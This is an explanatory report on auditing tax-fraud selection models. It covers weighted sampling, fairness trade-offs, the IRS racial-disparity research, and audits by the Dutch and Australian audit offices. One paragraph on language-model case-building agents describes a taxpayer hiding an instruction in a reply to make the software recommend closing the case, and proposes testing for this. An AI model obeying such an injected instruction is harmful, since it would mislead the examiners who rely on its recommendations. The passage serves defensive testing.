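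The auditor can sample some returns at a higher rate than others, as long as each return's chance of selection is known. To estimate the total number of frauds, the auditor gives each fraud found a weight of one divided by that return's chance of selection, then adds up the weights (the Horvitz–Thompson estimator). For example, the auditor could split the unflagged returns into the 100,000 with the highest scores and the other 842,500, and examine 2,500 from each group.

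| Group | Chance of selection | Frauds found | Weight | Estimated frauds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Higher scores | 1 in 40 | 30 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Lower scores | 1 in 337 | 2 | 337 | 674 |
| Total | | 32 | | 1,874 |

Without the weights, 32 frauds in 5,000 returns would suggest about 6,000 missed frauds, three times too many. The weighted estimate is somewhat more precise than one from a simple random sample, but finding one more fraud in the lower group would still raise it by 337. Weighting cannot correct for the absence of returns that had no chance of selection, such as those of a group that the authority excluded from the sample.

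*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* tested how well a method can select returns for revenue while also measuring misreporting across the population. The IRS has drawn about 15,000 returns a year at random for research and checked them almost line by line. The researchers treated those examinations, from 2006 to 2014, as a small population whose misreporting was known. They let each method select 600 returns a year and used the results to estimate average misreporting, not the number of frauds. They repeated the exercise 20 times with different subsets. Their own method groups returns by predicted risk, gives riskier groups a higher chance of selection and draws at random within each group.

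| Selection method | Under-reported tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread between runs | No-change rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Risk-weighted random draw | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Fully random draw | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The risk-weighted draw gave up little revenue and almost eliminated the bias, the amount by which the estimates were wrong on average, but its individual estimates varied a great deal. When bias and spread are combined, its typical error was about 31 percent, compared with 19 percent for the method that picked the highest predicted amounts, so the biased method would often have come closer.

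An auditor still has good reason to prefer the random draw. The auditor can calculate its spread from the sample and reduce it by examining more returns, but cannot detect the other method's bias without a random sample for comparison. In the study, giving low-risk groups a minimum chance of selection also reduced the spread. One version of this method cut it to 24.5 percent and still found $40.5 million.

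All these calculations assume that examiners recognise every fraud in the returns they check. If they miss the same share on flagged and unflagged returns, the authority will underestimate total fraud but measure recall correctly. They probably do better on flagged returns if the flag shows them where to look. Suppose they recognise 90 percent of the frauds on flagged returns and 60 percent on unflagged ones, and report 8,000 and 2,070 respectively. The true figures would then be about 8,890 and 3,450, and recall would be 72 percent instead of 79. This is a further reason to hide the flags from examiners.

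To estimate what share of errors an examiner catches, a second examiner can recheck some of the returns without seeing the first result. The comparison can count errors of any kind, since frauds alone are too rare. Suppose the second examiner finds errors in 90 of 500 returns, and the first had found 75 of those 90. The first examiner's recognition rate is then about 83 percent. The true rate is probably lower, because cash income or a foreign account may leave nothing for either examiner to find. The IRS adjusts its estimates for misreporting that examinations have trouble detecting, and researchers warn that its random examinations may give an inaccurate picture of people with very high incomes.

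Unfinished examinations can distort the estimate as much. Examiners might find 11 frauds but be unable to complete 200 of the 5,000 cases because the taxpayers have disappeared. Those 200 cases are unlikely to be typical, and ten frauds among them would raise the estimate of missed fraud from 2,070 to about 3,960, above the top of the original range. The auditor should report the unfinished cases separately and show the result under both neutral and pessimistic assumptions.

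### From the threshold to the repair

To check the threshold, the auditor rebuilds the queue from the stored scores. If 57,500 scores meet the threshold but the queue contains 58,300 returns, 800 arrived by some other route. The auditor can count how many returns each alternative threshold would flag, but can only estimate how many frauds it would catch. Examining extra randomly chosen returns with scores just above and below the present threshold makes that estimate more useful, since a general sample will include few returns near the threshold.

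Stability concerns how the score responds to changes that shouldn't matter. The auditor resubmits 1,000 returns with the attached documents in a different order or an expense of $6,000 changed to $6,001, and counts how many flags change. For drift, one common measure from credit scoring is the population stability index, which compares the share of returns in each score band now with the share when the developers built the model:

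index = sum over bands of (share now − share then) × ln(share now ÷ share then)

If the shares in the low, middle and high bands move from 70, 20 and 10 percent to 60, 25 and 15 percent, the index is about 0.05. Analysts conventionally treat anything below 0.1 as a small change and anything above 0.25 as a large one. However, the index measures only changes in the mix of scores, so it will not change if fraudsters learn to imitate honest returns. Auditors need fresh examination results to tell whether precision or recall has fallen.

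The audit should also cover ordinary computer security. INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, on a white paper by five state audit offices, notes that AI models tend to be part of larger IT systems. The auditor compares user accounts with the current staff list and checks whether one person can both change the threshold and approve the change. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. In tax, the auditor should also look for removed flags, because an official may be able to protect a friend by deleting one line from the queue, without touching the model.

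Next, the auditor watches officials at work and tests them with the planted cases described earlier. The auditor also uses the same stored scores and random examinations to test for unequal treatment of groups.

The system's owner should receive the draft findings and have a fixed period, perhaps four weeks, to correct factual errors and propose repairs. The auditor prints the owner's reply beside each finding, even if the auditor still disagrees. A promise to repair a fault does not close the finding. For example, if the rerun failed because the authority had overwritten its inputs, the auditor closes that finding only after a new rerun succeeds.

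### When a supplier owns the model

A purchased system needs the same audit, but the tax authority may be unable to provide the evidence. It can solve most of this problem through the contract. Brand and colleagues say that public bodies buying an AI system should consider technical documentation, access to both parties' datasets and monitoring after deployment. A tax authority should also require logs, notice of every update, the right to publish findings, and either a copy of each version or an archive, kept by the supplier, that auditors can use. The same terms should apply to subcontractors.

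The Netherlands Court of Audit found that two Dutch organisations had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. As a result, one of them could not independently check whether its software assessed passport photographs correctly.

If the supplier refuses to show the code, the auditor can still test the system from outside. One method is to submit 1,000 pairs of invented returns that differ in a single item, such as the date of filing, and compare the scores. Another is to submit returns that the supplier has never seen and whose outcomes are known. These tests can expose bad behaviour, but they can't rule it out, because a harmful rule may depend on a rare combination of items that nobody tried. The report should therefore state that the auditor could not assess the design, which does not mean that the auditor found it acceptable.

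The authority should run its own tests before it accepts the system and again once the system is in use. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for UK public bodies, covers both AI they buy and AI they build themselves. It separates tests of the model from tests of the whole system, including data flows and screens. This distinction is useful when the authority buys from a supplier such as Quantexa, because accurate software can still produce false flags if the authority connects it to the wrong data field.

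### When the model keeps learning

An audit of a model that keeps learning can be out of date by the time it is published. If the model updates itself every day, as the Belgian customs model does, it goes through 365 versions a year. The auditor therefore has to examine the update process, including which new data it uses, which tests each version must pass and who can restore an earlier one. Guidance from state auditors has begun to reflect this. The *AI auditing tool*, which Britain's National Audit Office produced with the audit offices of Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands, covers change control and live monitoring in its catalogue of risks.

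The authority has to save every version of the model, or at least one from each day on which the authority made decisions, with the data used to update it. The auditor can then pick 30 days at random, apply each day's stored update to the previous day's model, and check whether the result matches the model saved for that day. If it doesn't, the authority can't explain how the model reached its present state.

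The auditor also runs each sampled version on the same 10,000 returns, which the model must never be trained on. Comparing each version only with its predecessor can miss a gradual rise in errors. If the authority stops any update that adds more than five false flags on these returns, a model that is updated daily and adds three each time would always pass, yet have 600 more after 200 days. Comparing each version with the last one that people approved would reveal this increase.

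Random examinations also help to stop a learning model from repeatedly missing the same kinds of cases, as could happen with the model in the first section that kept selecting restaurants for inspection. But the developers need to weight these examinations according to their chance of selection when combining them with cases the model picked.

### When the same input gives different outputs

A language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, usually chooses each word partly by chance, so two runs on the same document can produce different summaries. Setting the model to always choose the most likely word reduces this variation, but small differences in how the supplier's computers do the arithmetic can still change the result. The supplier may also update the model without changing its name.

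A rerun can therefore miss a fault that occurred in the original run. Suppose the IRS's planned case-building agent summarizes the electrician's reply and, in one run out of 20, leaves out the building firm's letter on page 22. A single rerun would have a 5 percent chance of revealing the fault. Twenty reruns would have a 64 percent chance of revealing it at least once, and 60 reruns about 95 percent. Auditors would still need a stored copy of the original summary to know whether it mentioned the letter.

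A reasonable test would run the system 20 times on each of 200 closed cases. Before the runs, tax specialists list the facts that any fair summary must contain, and people then check the outputs against the list. The auditor reports how often the system leaves out each fact and how many cases have at least one omission. The 4,000 runs are not independent, because a badly scanned letter may cause the same failure all 20 times. The auditor therefore learns more from adding cases than from adding runs per case.

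The authority should save the model's settings and a log of each step the agent takes, along with the records already listed for the IRS pilot. Without the log, an auditor may not notice that a good summary came from a search of the wrong taxpayer's records. If the supplier withdraws the model, nobody can rerun it, and the stored outputs and logs are the only evidence. Auditors should also test for manipulation, since a taxpayer could hide an instruction in a reply telling the software to recommend closing the case. The auditor can add such an instruction to 50 copies of old files and see whether the recommendation changes.

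Standards for this work are still developing. Brand and colleagues argue that language models need their own audit guidelines and propose a framework for state audit offices. In its *ECA AI Strategy 2026–2030*, the European Court of Auditors plans to monitor and adopt "upcoming" requirements on auditing AI and to build up its own ability to audit AI.

### Who should carry it out

No type of auditor has the best access, independence and skill at once.

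| Auditor | Access | Independence | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Close to staff, code and daily data | Work for the authority they examine | Know the tax system, may lack statisticians |
| State audit office | Legal power to obtain records | Separate from the authority, reports to parliament | Strong on evidence, often short of AI specialists |
| Hired firm or university | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on who pays and controls publication | Can supply specialists, may not know tax |
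| Outside group without the authority's cooperation | Public records and cases that taxpayers share | No duty to the authority | Varies |

State auditors can examine systems that the public cannot see. GAO's review covered 65 IRS uses that were too sensitive for the public list or were exempt research projects. But the review took from April 2024 to March 2026, which is too slow to catch a fault during a filing season. OECD's *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, based on consultations with 15 institutions, also lists limited technical expertise among the main obstacles to their own use of AI, and an office that struggles to use AI will probably find it hard to audit.

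The audited authority may also lack skilled staff. The IRS's research and statistics unit lost 63 employees who had worked full-time or part-time on AI, so an auditor there may have trouble finding someone who can explain an old model.

It makes sense to divide the work. The tax authority's internal auditors can rerun a sample of scores every month, since they have ready access to the data and the test is inexpensive. The state audit office should control the random sample used to find missed fraud, because the tax authority has the most to lose from a bad result. A university statistician could check the weights in a few days.

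Brand and colleagues would like auditors to help developers from the design stage instead of only raising objections afterwards. Early advice can prevent expensive mistakes, such as failing to store inputs. But auditors who helped choose a threshold would later have to judge their own advice, so different people should do the advising and the auditing.

### A report that another auditor could repeat

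The report needs enough detail for a second auditor with the same access to reach the same figures. It should contain:

- the period, the components covered and those left out;
- each criterion, with its date and the pass mark set before testing;
- the fingerprints of the code, model and settings, and the versions of supporting software;
- the location of the stored inputs and the date on which the authority will delete them;
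- the list from which the auditor drew each sample, the random seed (a number that lets a computer repeat the draw) and each return's chance of selection;
- the definitions of fraud and error, and the instructions to examiners;
- the result of every test, including failed and abandoned ones, with the number of unfinished examinations;
- the calculations behind each estimate and its range;
- any evidence that the authority or supplier refused to provide;
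- each finding, the owner's reply, the deadline and the test that will close it;
- the auditors' names, qualifications, earlier work on the system and source of payment.

Some of this could help fraudsters or identify taxpayers, so the auditor may have to put it in a restricted annex. Before finishing, the audit team can ask a colleague who took no part in the audit to use the report and annex to redraw the sample, rerun 100 scores and recalculate the 2,070 missed frauds. If the colleague has to ask how to do any of this, the answer belongs in the report.

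## How can an audit tell whether selection is unfair?

An auditor has to decide which comparison counts as fair before testing whether a system treats groups of taxpayers unequally. Several comparisons are reasonable, and a system that passes one will usually fail another.

### Measures that conflict

Equal examination rates mean that the authority examines the same share of each group. This measure needs no examination results, but it doesn't account for whether the returns were wrong. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn et al., 2022) points out that even a perfectly accurate system would fail it if some groups misreport more often than others. Equal rates among compliant taxpayers mean that these taxpayers have the same chance of being examined in every group. Equal precision means that the same share of examinations finds something wrong in each group.

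Suppose a tax authority has 100,000 taxpayers each in the north and the south. In the north, 10 percent of returns are wrong, and in the south, 30 percent are. The table compares four ways of choosing whom to examine, with the northern figure first in each cell.

| What the authority equalises | Examination rate | Rate among compliant taxpayers | Precision | Share of wrong returns examined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
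| Examination rate and precision | 10% / 10% | 4.4% / 5.7% | 60% / 60% | 60% / 20% |
| Examination rate and rate among compliant | 10% / 10% | 4% / 4% | 64% / 72% | 64% / 24% |
| Rate among compliant and precision | 9% / 7% | 4% / 4% | 60% / 60% | 54% / 14% |
| Rate among compliant and share of wrong returns | 8.6% / 17.8% | 4% / 4% | 58% / 84% | 50% / 50% |

Equalising any two of the three measures pushes the third apart. The reason is arithmetic:

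rate among compliant taxpayers = examination rate × (1 − precision) ÷ (1 − error rate)

If both regions have the same examination rate and precision, the fraction has the same numerator for both, but its denominator is 0.9 in the north and 0.7 in the south. Honest southerners are therefore more likely to be examined than honest northerners. The conflict disappears only if the regions have the same error rate or the system never flags an honest return.

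For tax, the best place to start is probably the share of compliant taxpayers in each group who are selected for examination, because they bear the burden of an examination needlessly. The authority needs random examinations to measure this share, because it has to know how many compliant taxpayers each group contains.

Comparisons by income need a different standard. Economists call it vertical equity, which means giving people in different circumstances appropriately different treatment. Black and colleagues test one version, in which the examination rate must not fall as income rises. This requirement is a value judgement, though they base it partly on evidence that Americans with higher incomes misreport more often and by larger amounts.

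### Estimating race from a name and an address

The best-known test of this kind concerns race in the United States. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) analysed about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record race, so they used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the taxpayer was Black.

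If 12 percent of the population is Black, the starting odds that the electrician is Black are 0.12 ÷ 0.88, or about 0.14. If the electrician's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname twice as common and the neighbourhood four times as common, the odds rise to 0.14 × 3 × 2 × 4, or about 3.3, which is a probability of 77 percent. This assumes that the three clues are independent within each racial group. If people with that first name also tend to live in that neighbourhood, the calculation counts some evidence twice.

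The researchers then estimated the gap in two ways. Weighting each return by its probability probably understates the gap, because every return counts partly in both groups, which blends their averages. Regressing examinations on the probability likely overstates it, because a name or neighbourhood can be associated with examinations for reasons other than race, such as low income. The researchers could match about 2.5 million North Carolina taxpayers to voter records that include race, and for this group the first estimate was too low and the second too high. The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates.

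On this evidence, the IRS examined Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. At the lower estimate, it examined 1.24 percent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent of others.

Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers. Black taxpayers claim it more often, and the IRS examines claimants more often than most taxpayers, but this difference in claiming explains only about a fifth of the gap. Even among claimants, the IRS examined Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others. Software chose most of these returns without manual review and without using race, so deliberate discrimination by individual officials is an unlikely cause.

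### What the software was looking for

The most likely explanation for much of the gap is that the main program for selecting EITC returns looked for overclaimed refundable credits and gave little weight to unreported business income. The government pays refundable credits even to people who owe no tax.

Elzayn and colleagues tested how much this mattered using returns that the IRS had examined at random, whose errors they knew. They simulated different ways of choosing 1.45 percent of EITC claimants, the share the IRS actually examined.

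| Basis for choosing EITC returns | Black claimants examined | Other claimants examined |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actual selection for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total under-reported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total under-reported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Selecting claimants for under-reported tax instead of overclaimed credits reverses the racial gap in selection. Overclaimed credits often involve a child who does not meet the rules, and Black claimants made that error more often. The largest amounts of under-reported tax came mainly from people who had hidden so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black.

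Targeting total under-reported tax would also find more money, about $10,200 per selected return compared with $6,000 when targeting predicted overclaims. But it would shift examinations toward EITC returns with substantial business income, which cost the IRS about $370 each to examine, compared with about $23 for those without it. At the same examination rate, the total cost would rise nearly tenfold. The IRS would probably have to examine fewer claimants at first, although the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost.

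### Could the gap simply follow non-compliance?

An authority accused of unfair selection can reply that it examines some groups more often because their returns are wrong more often. The table partly supports this reply. If the IRS had known exactly who overclaimed credits and pursued the largest overclaims, it would still have examined Black claimants more often, by 1.08 percentage points. The actual gap was 1.96 points, so real differences in overclaiming could account for a little over half of it, if overclaims are the right thing to pursue.

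They don't account for the rest. Elzayn and colleagues found signs that errors in predicting overclaims also differed by race. Among claimants who had under-reported similar total amounts of tax, the IRS had still examined Black claimants more often.

A higher error rate isn't evidence of more dishonesty. A parent's unmarried partner generally can't claim the parent's child, even if the partner helps support the child. Lower marriage rates among Black Americans may therefore lead to more mistakes under the same rules.

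Random examinations of each group, covering every kind of error, would test the objection directly. The number needed depends on how common the error is. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that about 27 percent of Black claimants and 16 percent of others wrongly claimed a dependant. If an auditor knew each claimant's group for certain, about 250 random examinations per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large. For fraud, if the rates were 1.5 and 1 percent, the auditor would need about 7,700 per group. Both numbers rise if group membership has to be estimated.

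The auditor would also need to know what happened to people who never replied. GAO's *IRS Audit Selection Processes for Returns Claiming Refundable Credits* (2024) reports that 25 to 36 percent of examinations from the main selection program ended without a reply in fiscal years 2017 to 2022. The IRS counts these cases as changed returns. Suppose 1,000 examinations end with 100 returns confirmed as correct and 300 letters unanswered. The official no-change rate is 10 percent. Leaving out the unanswered cases raises it to 14 percent. If half of the people who didn't reply had filed correctly, the true rate is 25 percent.

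If a tax authority uses old examination results to plan new ones, it may end up selecting people who don't answer letters. This matters for race because the IRS's own research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. IRS officials told GAO that earlier research did not suggest many of the people who didn't reply were eligible for the credit, and that counting them as non-compliant overstated non-compliance by a similar amount for Black taxpayers and others. An auditor could check these claims by drawing 500 unanswered cases at random and trying to reach the taxpayers by telephone or in person.

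Data cannot settle whether $3,000 of overclaimed credit deserves more attention than $3,000 of hidden income. Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits, according to Elzayn and colleagues, so the agency should have to defend that choice openly.

### Rich and poor

For income, the important choice was between predicting whether a return is wrong and predicting by how much. Black and colleagues trained several models on about 72,000 random examinations from 2010 to 2014, and used each one to select 0.644 percent of all taxpayers. They counted a return as wrong if it understated the tax by more than $200.

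| Model | Tax found per year | No-change rate | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple model, similar to the IRS's traditional method | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Flexible model, predicts whether a return is wrong | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| The same, trained to catch wrong returns equally often at every income | $0.7 billion | 12.4% | $0.15 billion |
| The same, with examination rates that cannot fall as income rises | $3.0 billion | 4.0% | $0.10 billion |
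| Flexible model, predicts the amount | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

The flexible model that predicted whether a return was wrong seldom selected compliant taxpayers. But it selected mostly people with lower-middle and middle incomes and nobody from the top fifth, probably because small, common errors are easier to predict than errors in rich people's returns. Training it to treat income groups equally lost most of the revenue and still did not achieve equality among the few people selected. Predicting the size of the error instead moved examinations towards high incomes and more than tripled the tax found. However, nearly a quarter of the people examined had done nothing seriously wrong, so this way of making selection fairer between incomes burdens some compliant taxpayers.

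Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that the choice between predicting an error and predicting dollars caused the racial gap among EITC claimants. The gap depended instead on which errors counted. An auditor should therefore test both choices and not assume that a change that helps poor taxpayers will also help a racial minority.

The budget can undo a good choice of target. An examination in the top tenth of incomes can cost the IRS 41 times as much as the cheapest kind, a letter. When Black and colleagues gave the models a fixed $125 million and ranked taxpayers by predicted return per dollar, almost all the examinations fell on people with low incomes. However, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* that an additional dollar spent on examining the top tenth raises more than $12, compared with $5 for people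 below the median. An agency can therefore seek revenue without concentrating on the poor, but it needs enough skilled examiners to handle difficult returns.

The IRS's random examinations are weak at very high incomes, and both studies of the agency share that weakness. Black and colleagues also had no access to the IRS's exact models, so their results show what such models tend to do rather than what the agency's own model did.

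### What the IRS has changed

In September 2023 the IRS (2023) told Congress that its internal work had confirmed the general findings on race, and that it had begun to change how it selected EITC returns. It adjusted how the scoring used information about where children live. According to the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), the IRS also stopped taking a fixed number of cases from a pool whose make-up changed during the filing season, and began to pick the most productive cases as they arrived.

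The IRS began using a new scoring model in 2024, and the division responsible started 53 percent fewer EITC examinations in fiscal 2024 than the year before, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). Fewer examinations shrink the gap between the rates for Black claimants and others without making selection fairer. If the IRS had halved its EITC examinations for 2014 and chosen returns in the same way, the rates would have fallen from 3.00 and 1.04 percent to 1.50 and 0.52 percent, and Black claimants would still have been examined at 2.9 times the rate of others.

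Changes to selection itself are harder to judge. The IRS planned two pilots of machine-learning models. One would cover all kinds of EITC errors, and the other, which began in August 2024, covers business expenses on returns that claim refundable credits. GAO warned that the new scoring model might still have the old bias, because in IRS tests it selected many cases that ended without an adequate reply from the taxpayer.

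TIGTA found that the IRS had no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. IRS officials said that taxpayers with similar levels of non-compliance should face a similar risk of examination, which would be a good criterion if the IRS quantified it. For example, it could require that honest EITC claimants in one racial group face no more than 1.25 times the examination rate of those in another. In May 2025 the IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of selection every year.

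It is unclear whether that work continues in 2026. GAO has an open recommendation that the IRS calculate no-change rates without the unanswered cases. In the latest update GAO quotes, from January 2025, the IRS promised to provide the figures that June. The IRS does not appear to have published any results by race for the new model or the pilots.

Staffing may now affect fairness more than the models do. The IRS opened 26 percent fewer examinations of people with incomes above $400,000 in fiscal 2025 than a year earlier, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. UA.News' *New US audits of people earning $10 million or more fell 42%* reports that new examinations of that group fell by about 42 percent in fiscal 2026, to 2,153. Rich people may still have been examined indirectly, because examinations of large corporations and partnerships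 rose, and one partnership can have many wealthy partners. But *What are your chances of being audited* (Sahadi, 2026) notes that AI could lead to more examinations by mail, which cost less and fall mostly on people with lower incomes. Middle earners remain the least likely to be examined, according to *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026).

### Testing for proxies

An auditor can start looking for data that act as proxies for a protected trait by training a separate model to predict group membership from all the system's inputs. If the predictions are accurate, the inputs together contain information about the trait, even if no single input does. This doesn't prove that the system uses that information.

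Next, auditors can remove a suspect item, retrain the system and compare the results. Suppose leaving out the age of the tax number cuts the share of honest recent immigrants flagged from 12 to 7 percent, while recall falls only from 80 to 79 percent. Using the item would then flag many more honest immigrants while catching little extra fraud. If recall instead fell to 60 percent, the authority would have to look for a more direct measure of the same risk, such as income from only part of the year. Retraining matters because the model may rely on another proxy once the first is gone.

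Missing data can also be a proxy for race. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a taxpayer is related to a child. Elzayn and colleagues found that mothers' details were missing about equally often for children claimed by Black and other taxpayers, but fathers' details were missing much more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers. A Black father could look suspicious because of a gap in a government database. The IRS has since filled many gaps with help from the Social Security Administration, but TIGTA reports that fathers' details are still often missing, and more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white fathers.

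An audit can find some problems without statistics. GAO found risk scores that differed by sex and had not changed since 2001, and anyone who read the rules could have seen this.

### When nobody records ethnicity

For comparison, the Dutch agency DUO checked for fraud in student grants, a benefit rather than a tax. Students living away from their parents received about €200 a month more than those living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO decided whose address to check using simple rules that did not mention ethnicity but gave higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents.

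Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023) reports that DUO did not record students' origins, which made it difficult to check for discrimination. PwC, which investigated for the government, had to work without hard figures on migration background. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), it concluded that the rules had discriminated indirectly and that officials' own choices of whom to check had added to the problem.

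Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, then gave a group called Algorithm Audit figures on students' migration background. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that students of non-European descent received more home visits than others even when their risk scores were low. Comparing visits at the same score helps auditors find the cause of a gap. The rules are responsible for any part that comes from one group's higher scores, but a gap among students with the same score probably comes from something after the scoring, such as officials' own selection. Staff had known since 2010 that colleagues mainly picked vocational students with names that didn't sound Dutch, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, but nobody re-examined the risk profile.

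A tax authority could use the same arrangement, with the statistics office linking the records and returning only group totals. American law makes this difficult by restricting the exchange of confidential data between the IRS and the Census Bureau. GAO has asked Congress to consider changing the law, but Congress had not acted by March 2024.

Without such a link, the auditor has to estimate group membership. The method works for averages over many people but can't establish anyone's race, so it would be wrong to give the electrician's 77 percent to a caseworker. IRS officials told GAO that they would not use such predictions to select returns. The US study lacked at least one of the three clues for 27 percent of returns and could match fewer than half of the North Carolina records. Repeating the checks with voter records from six other states gave similar results, but for people who did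 not claim the EITC, the study could not show that its higher estimate was an upper limit. It also compared Black taxpayers with everyone else combined, which could hide a gap affecting Hispanic taxpayers, for example. A small gap estimated this way is therefore weak evidence that selection is fair, especially for a group whose names and neighbourhoods are not distinctive.

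## What have audits of tax authorities' systems found?

Most of the evidence on unequal selection comes from researchers who gained access to tax records. Official auditors have usually examined instead whether a tax authority knows which systems it runs, who approved them, and what tests it kept on file.

### Two Dutch tax models, then nine other algorithms

In June 2019 the Netherlands Court of Audit published one of the few audits that report how well a tax model selects returns. It examined the tax authority's models for VAT refunds and income tax. The VAT model doubled the share of selected returns that contained errors, from 17 to 34 percent, but about two-thirds of the selected returns still had no errors.

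A stricter threshold could produce such a rise on its own by leaving out doubtful cases, but it would normally reduce the tax collected. Receipts instead rose by about €60 million a year, so the model was probably ranking returns better. The percentages don't show how many errors the authority missed. The €60 million was only 8 percent of the €750 million a year that the authority eventually expected from all its new instruments and risk models.

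Staff numbers limited how useful any model could be. The authority found about a million potential errors a year, but its inspectors could check only about 350,000. Nobody weighed the cost of more inspectors against the revenue they would bring in. The Court of Audit recommended that the State Secretary for Finance explain these staffing decisions to parliament.

The Court's main criticism was that the models did not follow the authority's own supervision policy. Under that policy, officials should correct returns that declare too much as well as those that declare too little, but the models selected only people suspected of declaring too little. The state secretary promised to adapt the models.

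The Court found no signs that the models profiled taxpayers unethically or led to more checks on certain groups, but it examined only the two models it had chosen. In June 2019 the same authority was still running its childcare-benefit model, which scored applicants partly on nationality. It had also spent years using its fraud register, FSV, to place income taxpayers in a higher-risk group. The Court would surely have reached a very different conclusion had it audited either system.

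The Court of Audit also pointed out that the Dutch government had no standards for such models, and asked for some. In 2021 it produced its own framework in consultation with government organisations, and in May 2022 it reported on nine algorithms it had checked against that framework. According to the Court, three met all the basic requirements. One assesses whether people are medically fit to drive, another matches traffic fines to number plates, and the third checks benefit payments.

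None of the three algorithms belonged to the tax authority, and none of the nine was used to select tax returns. The closest to a tax system was an algorithm for housing benefit, run by the Benefits department of the Tax and Customs Administration. It pays automatically if an application clearly meets the conditions and sends other applications to an official. The department failed on its IT general controls. This finding concerns benefits, but a tax department in the same organisation could easily have similar weaknesses.

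The Court of Audit picked algorithms that posed high risks or had a large impact on people and businesses, and it wanted a variety of types and policy areas, so the result of three out of nine is not an estimate for the whole government. It recommended written agreements with suppliers, working IT controls, and regular checks for bias during design and use.

In response, the State Secretary for Digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. The police and the migration service were less cooperative, and the Court called their response worrying. The Court also warned that withdrawing algorithms carries risks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

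### Fourteen approved models in Australia

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) has published the most detailed account of how a tax authority builds its models, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025). ANAO rated the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) "partly effective" in its governance of AI, its arrangements for designing, developing and deploying models, and its monitoring of the results.

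The auditors read emails and other records, interviewed officials, had staff walk them through the systems, and analysed selected models. Their criteria came from ISO/IEC 42001, Australia's AI ethics principles, a national assurance framework and the ATO's own policies. They focused on the 14 models the ATO deployed between July 2023 and mid-May 2024, and on a separate group of models for work-related expenses.

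The table gives some of ANAO's results for the 14 models.

| Evidence the auditors looked for | Models that had it |
|---|---:|
| Business approval before deployment | 14 |
| Signed record that the model ran successfully | 12 |
| Data ethics assessment | 10 |
| Assessment of bias and fairness during development | 0 |
| Technical benchmarks to meet before deployment | 0 |
| Testing by the staff who would use the results | 0 |
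| Technical performance measures after deployment | 1 |
| Monitoring of effects such as revenue or staff hours | 0 |
| Completed evaluation | 1 |

Managers approved every model, but no model had to meet a technical benchmark first, so the managers had little basis for refusing.

Some of the approvals were also unreliable. The auditors found no evidence that anyone had approved 15 of the 14 models' 33 design documents, yet ATO officers had signed checklists confirming that all 33 were "reviewed and accepted" before deployment. The ATO explained that it finalises these documents when it delivers a model and may record later changes elsewhere. That may account for some of the gaps, but an auditor who had looked only at the checklists would have missed all of them.

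ANAO also found officers who had changed a model's code and then reviewed their own changes. For two of the 14 models, the ATO had not separated the people who built the software from those who put it into use. The models ran on a cloud platform, which the ATO had approved on condition that staff confirm its security controls worked. By June 2024, staff had not finished these checks or planned the remaining ones, and nobody had reviewed the cloud provider's security reports for two years.

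The ATO had some excuse, since all 14 models had been in use for less than a year when ANAO assessed them, which is early for an evaluation. The ATO also said that technical measures were hard to develop for ten of the models because those models learn without examples of known outcomes. There is indeed no right answer to compare with during learning. But if officials later examine the cases that such a model selects, the ATO can count how many were wrongly selected.

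ANAO's most quoted figure is that 32 of the ATO's 43 models (74 percent) had no completed data ethics assessment. The figure is accurate but overstates how often the ATO broke its own rule, which since January 2022 has required assessments only for new models and older ones that changed significantly. By the ATO's count, 22 models were new and two had changed significantly. Twelve of the new models and both of the changed ones lacked an assessment, so the ATO broke its rule for 14 of 24 models (58 percent). ANAO did not accept that only two older models had changed significantly, because under the ATO's guidance any update to the data or the model counts as a significant change. The rate of non-compliance therefore depends on which definition of significant change is used, but it is high under both.

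### What a strike rate of 98 percent leaves out

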